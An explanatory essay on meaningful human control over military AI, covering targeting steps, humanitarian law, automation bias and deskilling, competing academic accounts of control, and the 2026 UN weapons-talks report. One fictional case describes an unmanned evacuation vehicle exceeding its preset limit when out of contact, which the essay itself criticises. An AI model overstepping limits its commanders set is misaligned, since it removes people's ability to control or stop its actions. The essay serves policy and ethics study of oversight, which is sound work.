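# Meaningful human control over military AI and the deskilling of human judgement

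## What do human control and human judgement mean in the use of force?

Armed forces use software to search surveillance video, suggest targets, draft plans of attack and, in some weapons, strike without any further action by a person. "Meaningful human control" is the common name for the demand that people keep control of decisions to use force. Definitions differ, but the core is that people should have enough knowledge, time, authority and technical means to determine how their side uses force, and should be able to answer for it.

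Human judgement is narrower than human control. It is a person's own assessment of a case, such as whether a building is a lawful target or whether the civilian harm an attack would probably cause is excessive. Whether the person who has control also exercises judgement depends on how targeting decisions are made in practice.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for joint targeting, divides a fast-moving attack into six steps: find something, fix it (identify and locate it), track it (keep watching it), target it (choose whether and how to attack), engage it (attack) and assess the result. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under some trees. It may be a rocket launcher or a lorry.

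Finding means noticing the vehicle and sorting it according to whether it needs quick action, can wait for slower planning, is on the list of things the force must not strike, or needs another look. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) counts this among the prime uses of machine learning, because it involves correlating more intelligence than human analysts can get through. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, applies image recognition to video and satellite pictures to detect, classify and track objects. Such software acts as a filter, because an analyst who works from the objects it has marked may never look at the rest of the footage.

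To identify the vehicle, operators turn more sensors on it, establish what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay there. Software can advise them by comparing the vehicle's outline with a stored profile and suggesting a label. A person or a system then has to keep the vehicle in view. If the drone loses it behind a ridge, the crew will probably have to identify it again, because the vehicle that comes out on the far side may be a different one.

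Choosing a target takes the most work. Staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when the force may fire). They pick a weapon and estimate the harm to anyone nearby, and a person with the authority approves or refuses the strike. Software can rank possible targets, match weapons to them and calculate the likely damage. During the attack, the crew keeps watching for changes that would alter the decision. Afterwards, the force assesses what it hit and whether to strike again.

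When a force already knows about a target, it can spread the same work over days or weeks. In the slower NATO procedure that Sari describes, candidates pass through a check on the quality of the intelligence, a legal review, a ranking and the commander's approval. Just before the strike, somebody must confirm that the object in view is the one on the list. Automated tools now help at every stage, though less with judging how far to trust a given piece of intelligence, and no existing system runs the whole procedure. Sari concludes that target selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates and has no single moment of choice. Identifying who pressed the button therefore does not establish whether a human being made the decision.

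### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. This is close to the characterisation that states have negotiated at the United Nations. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), signals from the surroundings trigger the strike when they match a general profile, such as the shape of a type of tank or the signature of a type of radar. The user therefore does not choose the specific target and probably will not know in advance what it will be. Such a weapon does not require AI. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, whereas Sari excludes them, arguing that a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off and never searches or compares.

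A decision-support system gives people analysis, target nominations or plans, and leaves the formal decision to them. Habsora, an Israeli system with no weapon of its own, reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts. The ICRC likewise holds that a system that feeds information to a weapon does not make the weapon autonomous as long as a human makes the decision.

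That line depends on there being a human decision, however minimal. Sari takes seriously the objection that a person who merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals could keep a system outside the legal definition. A weapon's design also doesn't always determine where the line falls. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars, compares each radio emission with a stored library and dives on a match without further human confirmation. With the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a particular target to each weapon. According to the manufacturer, the buyer's own policy determines whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target.

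Military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, like the officer who approves or rejects Habsora's suggestions. A person on the loop can stop a system that would otherwise go ahead, like the operator of a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. A person out of the loop takes no part once the system is running, like someone who launches a Harpy, which then picks a radar to attack on its own. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons now in use and can intervene, with mines the main exception.

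Terms such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are useful, but they describe only a person's position in the sequence of an attack. An officer in the loop who approves a strike after a five-second glance may contribute less to the outcome than a commander out of the loop who spent a week deciding where, for how long and against which targets a weapon could operate.

### Three legal questions

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules that bear on every attack. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) set them out for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems). Each rule requires somebody to answer a question before the attack.

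The rule of distinction requires an attacker to judge whether a person or object is a combatant or military objective, or a civilian or civilian object. The answer can change within the hour. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a lawful target only while the army uses it that way.

An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Bombing one parked army lorry outside a crowded clinic would very likely be disproportionate, while bombing a depot that supplies a whole front would very likely be proportionate if the only expected civilian harm were some broken windows in the next street. Most real cases are less clear, and there is no common unit for measuring lives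 against military advantage. *JP 3-60* therefore treats the casualty estimate as information for the commander, who must not base the decision on a numerical process alone.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. Sari takes an example from the British military manual. An enemy headquarters is put on the target list, but the unit then moves elsewhere, so the building may no longer be a military objective and somebody has to check again before the strike. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, which include danger to the attacker's own troops and a shortage of surveillance aircraft. Attackers with more time and better means have to do more.

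The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a human being must answer all three questions. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand this over to a machine process. With an autonomous weapon, they must do so in advance for every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under tight limits on targets, area and duration. Sari argues that part of the checking must happen after launch, inside the weapon, because the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack, and at launch nobody knows which object that will be. With a Harpy, people decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, and the weapon then establishes that a particular emitter is one of them. Sari still holds the people who plan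 the attack to their legal duties.

The dispute makes little practical difference for radars, because the emission that defines the category also identifies the object. The ICRC's concern matters much more when the targets are people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look the same to a sensor as one about to raise a rifle to fire, but the law protects only the soldier who is surrendering. A target profile written a day earlier cannot determine which of them the weapon is facing.

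### Judgement without control, and control without judgement

Judgement means assessing the case, and control means having the power to put that assessment into effect. Of the four requirements for meaningful human control, knowledge and time mainly support judgement, while authority and technical means support control.

Human control and human judgement can exist without each other. An analyst who realises that a supposed rocket launcher is a lorry has judged correctly, but cannot stop the attack if the weapon is already in flight and has no recall link. A junior officer who sees the mistake but has no authority to interrupt is in the same position. Conversely, an operator may have a working cancel button and full permission to press it, but no information with which to judge whether the attack should be stopped.

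Suppose a ship's air-defence crew sees a fast object approaching on radar. The display labels it a missile, and the gun will fire in ten seconds unless somebody cancels. The crew is on the loop and able to cancel, so it has control. But in that time it can judge little more than whether the speed and height fit a missile, and whether the object answers the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. It has no time to check with an airport. Most of the judgement has to come earlier, from whoever decides to run the gun in automatic mode and chooses the sector, the target profiles and how close to civilian traffic it will operate. The ICRC observes that militaries typically use such weapons against objects like incoming missiles, and mostly in places without civilians. This does much to make such a short check tolerable. If the ship moves next to a busy air route, ten seconds may be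 far too short.

Suppose a planning cell has two days to decide whether to strike a building that a decision-support system has nominated as an enemy headquarters. The cell is in the loop because no strike happens without its approval. Its members can ask how old the telephone data are, send a drone to see who goes in and out, consult a lawyer, choose a smaller bomb, wait until the neighbours have left for work, or call off the strike. Because these checks are feasible, the law also calls for them.

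Having two days gives the planning cell the opportunity to judge, but doesn't ensure that it does. Under *JP 3-60*, staff condense long target folders into short briefs, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. If the analysts assumed that the software had checked its sources, and the lawyer relied on the analysts, staff may brief the commander on a building that no one has assessed. A large number of targets can also leave little time for judgement. If the cell works round the clock, two days allow 48 hours for one building but only about 14 minutes each for 200. The cell may therefore end up exercising no more judgement than the ship's crew, despite having far more control on paper.

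### Three ways in which judgement fails

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a lorry because the software labelled it a rocket launcher. There are at least three quite different explanations.

The officer may have been able to see the mistake but failed to look properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It occurs in the moment and can affect people who have all the skill the check requires. The air-defence crew is exposed to it because ten seconds leave little time for a second opinion. The planning cell might overlook a school next door because the software did not mark it.

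Or the officer may once have been able to read such images but have lost the ability over years in which software read them. This loss is called deskilling, and it can go unnoticed for as long as the software is right.

The remaining possibility is that the officer never learned the skill. Someone who joins after the software arrives, and always trains with its labels on the screen, may never develop it. This differs from deskilling because the officer has no earlier skill to refresh and may not notice that anything is missing.

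An officer who wrongly approves a strike on a lorry that software has mislabelled may have failed to use a skill, lost it, or never had it. Showing the officer the raw images without the label could help distinguish these cases. An officer who now sees a lorry had the skill and did not use it. One who cannot tell, but passed the same test ten years ago, has lost the skill, and one who could never have passed has a gap in training. The difference matters because allowing an extra minute before firing, or switching the software off, may help an officer who can read the image but will not help one who cannot. In all three cases, the officer's formal control is intact, with full authority to refuse the strike and a working cancel button.

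## What makes human control meaningful?

The term "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The ministry's 2011 doctrine was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step. The doctrine said this would also be legal if the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the rules of engagement.

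Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, explains why the minister's promise settled so little. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a minimal sense. The group therefore asked Britain to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and named three minimum conditions. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target's surroundings, why the system suggested that object, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a person must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

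That November the group took the phrase to Geneva, where diplomats were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. In an example that later writers often repeat, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) describes somebody who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else. That person is in the loop but does not control the attack. A less famous but probably more useful example concerns artillery shells that search a patch of ground for anything with the heat signature of an armoured vehicle's engine and strike the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. The commander chooses where the patch lies but not which object is struck. If the patch is small and the search is short, the commander should know what else is there and be able to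 weigh the risk to civilians. So the group accepted from the start that people can exercise control partly through limits on area and time.

At the same meeting, Human Rights Watch (2013) called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". As the phrase spread, people often shortened it to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that without "over individual attacks", the phrase could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack.

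### An approval in 20 seconds

Suppose a decision-support system nominates a house as an enemy command post. An officer sees an aerial photograph, the label, a confidence score of 87 per cent and an automated estimate of civilian harm. Nobody else has examined the house. The officer has trained on the system, is free to reject the nomination and will be accountable for the strike. After 20 seconds the officer approves it, and an aircraft bombs the house.

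The officer meets Article 36's conditions on action and accountability but not its condition on information. The score shows how strong the match is but not the reason for it, and little on the screen describes the street. Elsewhere, Article 36 requires more, asking for "legal decision-making and deliberative moral reasoning" by human beings for each attack. It is hard to see how one person could do both in 20 seconds without preparation.

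Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, begin with two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. From there Roff and Moyes arrive at four elements:

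- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information on the outcome sought, on how the technology works and on the context of use.
- A person acts in time, and can intervene in time.
- Somebody is accountable to a certain standard.

"In time" does not specify a number of seconds. An officer who already knew the neighbourhood and the software's record of errors might satisfy all four elements in 20 seconds. The officer in the example knows only what the screen shows, so does not satisfy the second element.

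Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from the weapons that armed forces already use. In their account, meaningful human control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use. They explained this starting point in an article for Just Security, a law and policy site, arguing that a definition must have missed what is new about autonomy if it rules out large numbers of weapons that have been used without controversy for decades.

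These components don't set a minimum time or require moral deliberation. Twenty seconds would be enough if the information on the screen established that the strike was lawful. It might well do so for a lone tank in a desert, but it hardly could for a house in a street, because neither the photograph nor the score shows who is inside.

### Grading control by who does what

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, grades control by how people and software divide the work:

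1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto.
5. Software selects and attacks with no further human part.

The officer's approval belongs at level 3. Sharkey rejects that level because it encourages automation bias, and accepts level 2 only if the person deliberates about the targets. The scale is easy to apply, but it measures how the work is divided between person and software, not how well the person thinks. If the software offered five houses instead of one, the officer would move up to level 2, even with only four seconds to consider each house.

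Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt a version of these levels but deny that one level can suit every weapon and use. They argue that human control has three purposes: catching the machine's errors before they kill civilians, ensuring that a court could hold somebody criminally responsible, and keeping decisions about life and death with moral agents. How much control this requires depends on the mission (what the target is, and whether the operation is defensive or planned in advance), the place (above all, whether civilians are there) and how the system works. A weapon that loiters for hours, learns or moves in a swarm is harder to predict and needs more control.

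They turn this into if-then rules with a strict default. Levels 1 and 2 apply unless states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. Level 4 might be acceptable for guns that only shoot down incoming missiles. Level 3 might be acceptable where there are no civilians, as on the high seas, or where people chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 5 is prohibited unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person.

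The officer's approval is presumed not to be meaningful control, because software found the house and the house is on a street where civilians may be present. The approval could count as meaningful if planning staff had chosen the house the day before and the officer was only checking it. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a bus has parked outside, but not to find out whether the building is a command post.

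### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory comes from two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they adapted it from the free will debate, in which philosophers ask what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who knows they should help somebody in trouble in the street, but cannot go out, fails the first condition. A brainwashed person fails the second, because their behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and apply both conditions to the whole system of people, screens and weapons.

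Their first condition, *tracking*, is that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect. To make this exact they borrow from Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. Take a commander who uses some method to find out whether there are children at a target. The method tracks the fact if both of these hold:

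- If there were children at the target, the method would indicate children.
- If there were none, it would not.

A correct result on one occasion is therefore not enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system must track people's reasons as well as the facts, so that a strike does not happen if the reason for it disappears. No system does this perfectly, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for each purpose.

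Whether the officer had meaningful control depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a family had moved into the house that morning. If the software could not have noticed and the officer would have approved the strike anyway, the arrangement did not track the most important reason not to strike. The strike was therefore not under meaningful human control, even if the house really was a command post. But if a drone was watching the door and the system would have withdrawn the nomination when a child came out, the approval could pass on this point, even if the officer still had only 20 seconds.

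The second condition is *tracing*. Drunk drivers may be in no state to control a car at the moment of a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person at two moments to many people and a machine. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system there must be at least one who meets two requirements at once:

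- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects.

Tracing requires the same person to understand the machine and accept responsibility for its use. In one of their cases, the programmers understand the machine's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the machine because they lack training. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, so nobody is in control. The 20-second officer, who expects to answer for the strike but doesn't know how far to trust a score of 87 per cent, could easily be one of those commanders.

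According to the theory, a highly autonomous weapon could be under meaningful human control. Control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it. Even a war crime could be under meaningful human control, because a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, is fully in control of what follows.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between those of Peter Asaro and Mark Roorda on when humans must exercise control. Asaro requires a human decision close in time to each attack, while Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedure before launch. They agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that a procedure ensures understanding. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to assess before using an autonomous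 weapon. It includes how well the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A procedure can require a general to assess all this without ensuring that the general is able to.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can build into a system. First, the system has explicit limits on the morally loaded situations in which it may operate. Second, the people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. Third, each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the machine's actions are explicitly linked to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. The third property applies most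 directly to the officer, who bears all the blame for the strike but has only 20 seconds to prevent a mistake.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*), uses the example of a smart thermostat to argue against tracking. The thermostat senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to match. A colleague visits whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous, but the owner is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. It has not responded to an important moral reason, yet Wood argues that it was under the owner's control all along and that the owner simply forgot about the colleague.

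Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that their "system" includes the owner, so the forgetfulness is a failure of tracking. But then they would seem to have to deny that the owner controlled the heating, which is odd. The answer also fits badly with their own example of the criminal commander, who counts as being in control although the weapon does not follow the law. In that example the reasons that matter are the ones the commander actually has, while in the case of the family in the house they are the ones the officer ought to have. They need to say which they mean, because a careless officer counts as being in control on the first reading but not on the second.

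### Why the accounts disagree

On these facts, the 20-second approval does not clearly meet the standard in any of these accounts, though it comes closest to meeting Horowitz and Scharre's. The accounts would differ more if planners had studied the house for two days. Amoroso and Tamburrini could then accept the officer's quick confirmation. So could Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, provided that someone in the chain understood the software and a change at the house would have stopped the strike. Article 36 probably could as well, because it takes the planners' knowledge into account. Sharkey's scale gives no clear answer, since it grades one person's interaction with one program and here several people share the work.

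The disagreement is partly about when the thinking has to happen and whether one person's thinking can stand in for another's. It is also about whether carelessness is a lack of control or a misuse of it. Wood gives the example of a person who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where each bullet lands but does control the gun, and uses it in a criminally negligent way. By that reasoning, an officer who approves a house as a target without thinking has control and misuses it. For Roff and Moyes, an officer who only reacts to the computer's cue never had control in the relevant sense.

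Nobody in this debate defends the careless officer, but whether thoughtless approval is an absence of control or a misuse of it affects what a rule would do. If control is absent, a rule requiring it also forbids the working conditions that make approval thoughtless, such as a queue of nominations that leaves 20 seconds for each. If control is misused, the armed force has complied with the rule and the fault is the officer's. Roff and Moyes's reading, that control is absent, is better for a rule about institutions because the officer did not choose the length of the queue.

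### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook recommends adopting meaningful human control as a standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" until somebody works out what it means in practice. Zamani, an international lawyer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that Article 36's first paper used the phrase for both a duty concerning each attack and the line between permitted and prohibited weapons. He also asks whether the standard forbids software that replaces a whole planning staff or only requires it to have an off switch.

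The 20-second case supports this complaint. A military that wanted to keep such approvals could cite Horowitz and Scharre while its critics cited Sharkey, and both sides would be calling for meaningful human control.

There are some replies to the objection that "meaningful human control" is vague. Article 36 (2016) describes the phrase as a policy formulation, and proposes that states start from the human control that a weapon lacks instead of first trying to define autonomy. The phrase was meant to open a negotiation. Diplomats have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no more exact. The law of war also already relies on words like "feasible" and "excessive". Lawyers can apply those words because manuals, training and past cases have clarified what they mean, but there has been much less time to do the same for "meaningful human control".

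Others have tried to say directly what meaningful control consists of. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, merges earlier proposals into five linked parts. Awareness of the weapon and the situation guides the choice of weapon and the control of context, such as where and when to use it. This awareness, together with control of context, lets people predict what the weapon will do, and accountability depends on the other four parts. The officer lacks awareness, probably for reasons Kwik lists: poor knowledge of the system, too much trust in it, or too little knowledge of the surroundings. Zamani proposes a more limited use of the phrase, mainly as a framework for design rules and legal reviews before a weapon enters service, because it may not be workable as a test in combat.

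Wood argues that the standard works demand human control but often don't specify what it would look like. Where they do specify it, they may forbid too much. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) calls for human control over individual attacks, not just over whole operations. Read strictly, this would outlaw guns that have defended ships and vehicles against missiles for years, because no person can approve each shot in time. Wood calls such a standard a "ban in disguise".

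Wood's own specification relies on limits that people set in advance. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when enemy tanks are still out but farmers are indoors. They can also cap its range, set it to shut off after an hour, and decide what combination of radar, sound and ground vibration counts as a target. Wood takes from Sean Welsh a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people make the rules that the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He places meaningful control in the policy loop, so a weapon can be under meaningful control even if nobody is watching when it fires.

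The charge of seeking a disguised ban is fair to Human Rights Watch, except that the organisation says openly that only a prohibition will do. It is less fair to Article 36, which discussed limits on area and time in 2013 and accepted that one attack may include several target objects. Article 36 never specified a number of square kilometres or minutes, though, and Wood's hour is only an illustration. Wood's argument also assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field. It works best when the targets are tanks. When they are people, the problem of the surrendering soldier remains, because limits on area or time do not enable a sensor to recognise surrender.

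### The people behind the operator

Another objection is that the standard focuses on the operator and ignores the people who did most to shape the outcome. Zamani calls the operator a latecomer. By the time the officer looks at the screen, an engineer has decided that it will show a score but not the reasons for it. Someone else has set the score a house needs to appear there, and a headquarters has arranged the work so that each nomination gets 20 seconds. Any of these decisions may have affected the strike more than the officer's did.

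This is a good objection to the button-and-light example and to Sharkey's levels, but a weak one against most of the other accounts. Article 36 included planners from the first paper onward. Roff and Moyes want mechanisms of control before, during and after the use of a weapon, and at levels of command above the single attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go furthest. They discuss airliners that swerve automatically to avoid a collision. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, but they can check this only by relying on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. The designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible, and a screen that gives a score without reasons would breach that duty.

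Spreading control over many people creates the opposite danger, because everyone in the chain can then blame somebody else, as the programmers and commanders did. The tracing condition guards against this by requiring one identifiable person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. This is hard to meet for software that several companies built and several headquarters use, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently meet it.

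### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think that "control" is the wrong word for armed forces. They take "control" to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. This depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person loses the speed that the machine was bought for. They add that Western armies do not run their own people this way. Under "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army, commanders state their intent (the purpose, the method in outline and the desired end state), set limits on risk, and leave subordinates to work out the details. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. The human commander would decide what is to happen and why, the machine would determine how, and accountability would rest on the unit's rules and discipline instead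 of on one person's ability to stop the machine.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is badly wounded, and aircraft cannot get through. The commander entrusts the soldier to an unmanned ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. The commander picks the second, which is partly hidden by trees, prioritises concealment over speed, and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this but has no connection, so it takes the detour on its own. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

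Hepworth and colleagues count the detour as a success for delegation, but it also shows a weakness, because the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it and approval came only afterwards. In an evacuation, the detour adds a few minutes and some wear on the machine. In an attack, the equivalent of a 7 per cent detour might be a strike on a building just outside the approved area, which no later approval could undo. Mission command among people also depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not carry over to machines. Unlike a machine, a human lieutenant also knows that exceeding an order can lead to a court martial.

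Hepworth and colleagues also criticise a narrower idea of control than the theory they want to replace. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anybody to supervise a machine from moment to moment. A commander who understands a machine, gives it limits that it reliably respects, and accepts responsibility for the result would satisfy both tracking and tracing. "Command" may still be the better word for officers, who already have doctrine and training for it. Hepworth and colleagues would probably accept the 20-second approval if the strike fell within the commander's intent and limits. The hard question would then be whether anybody had considered houses like this one when setting those limits.

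### Attention as the test

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) argues that "meaningful" is too passive as well as too vague. An armed force can have a responsible chain of command and a working kill switch without anyone being obliged to use them. He proposes "mindful" control instead, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and monitors their own state of mind as well as the target. Such users notice when they are too tired to decide, or when they are trusting the machine out of habit. An interface could help by blocking approval until the user has checked through other sources that no civilians are nearby. After a strike that went wrong, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive and had questioned the software's output.

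Mindfulness fills a gap in the other accounts, most of which describe what the officer must have but give little detail on what the officer must do with it. Holland Michel also holds that nobody can rush a mindful act, so the 20-second approval would almost certainly fail. But attention is hard to prove afterwards, and an investigator may have only a log showing an approval after 20 seconds. Attention also cannot make up for missing information. An officer could concentrate fully on the photograph, the label and the score for ten minutes and still not find out who was in the house. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the official vocabulary, and offers mindfulness at least as a test of whether control was meaningful. It is more convincing in that role, alongside the requirements for information and authority.

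## What have states agreed at the United Nations?

In September 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and on measures for keeping people in control of them, but not on a treaty. In November they decided to keep drafting until 2028 and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

### How the parties reached a common text

The parties took up the subject in 2013 by asking their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, so a single party can block a text. In 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. This let opponents of a treaty help draft its possible contents without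 agreeing that there should be one.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a single "rolling text" and revised it as states' positions changed. By 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was a fairly complete draft. In March 2026, In den Bosch said that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, ThePrint reported.

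Much of the final bargaining took place in a few days. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report from 7 July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before the group's last session was due to end. On the last evening, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" so that delegates could continue. The group officially adopted the report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had proposed last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The complaint is in the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting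 Parties*.

### Which weapons the report covers

Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology, all "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari, who quotes the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), considers it a mixed success.

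Shortly before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch put on record how delegations had understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose or main function. On that reading, a gun built to shoot down missiles is covered if it could also find and kill people without an operator's help.

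He also explained how far a person can narrow down the target before a weapon ceases to count as autonomous. Under the December draft, a weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets. The final paragraph keeps this rule but distinguishes setting parameters from choosing a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified. If staff find a column of tanks and send a weapon against it, the weapon apparently falls outside the description, but it is covered if they set it to look for a type of tank and it selects which ones to attack. A Harpy that searches for enemy radars would therefore be covered.

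Sari worries mainly about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that the new words mean the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target and the program that checks it may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, paragraph 25 could cover any part capable of contributing. States might then have to review the lawfulness of equipment that is not itself a weapon.

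The report still does not cover most decision-support systems, because an officer has to approve each strike. This is true even if the officer knows little about the house being targeted and approves the strike after 20 seconds. The report might cover the same software if the network could also attack without approval.

### What happened to the clauses on control

The December draft listed measures for states to take to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July draft kept most of these measures in paragraph 36 and added some new requirements elsewhere. Delegations reopened the list in September.

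**Anticipating effects.** The December draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the same prohibition in the July draft. Anticipation is also a recurring idea in the final report, which In den Bosch summarised as requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Singapore argued for keeping the word "anticipated" because the law does not require perfect prediction.

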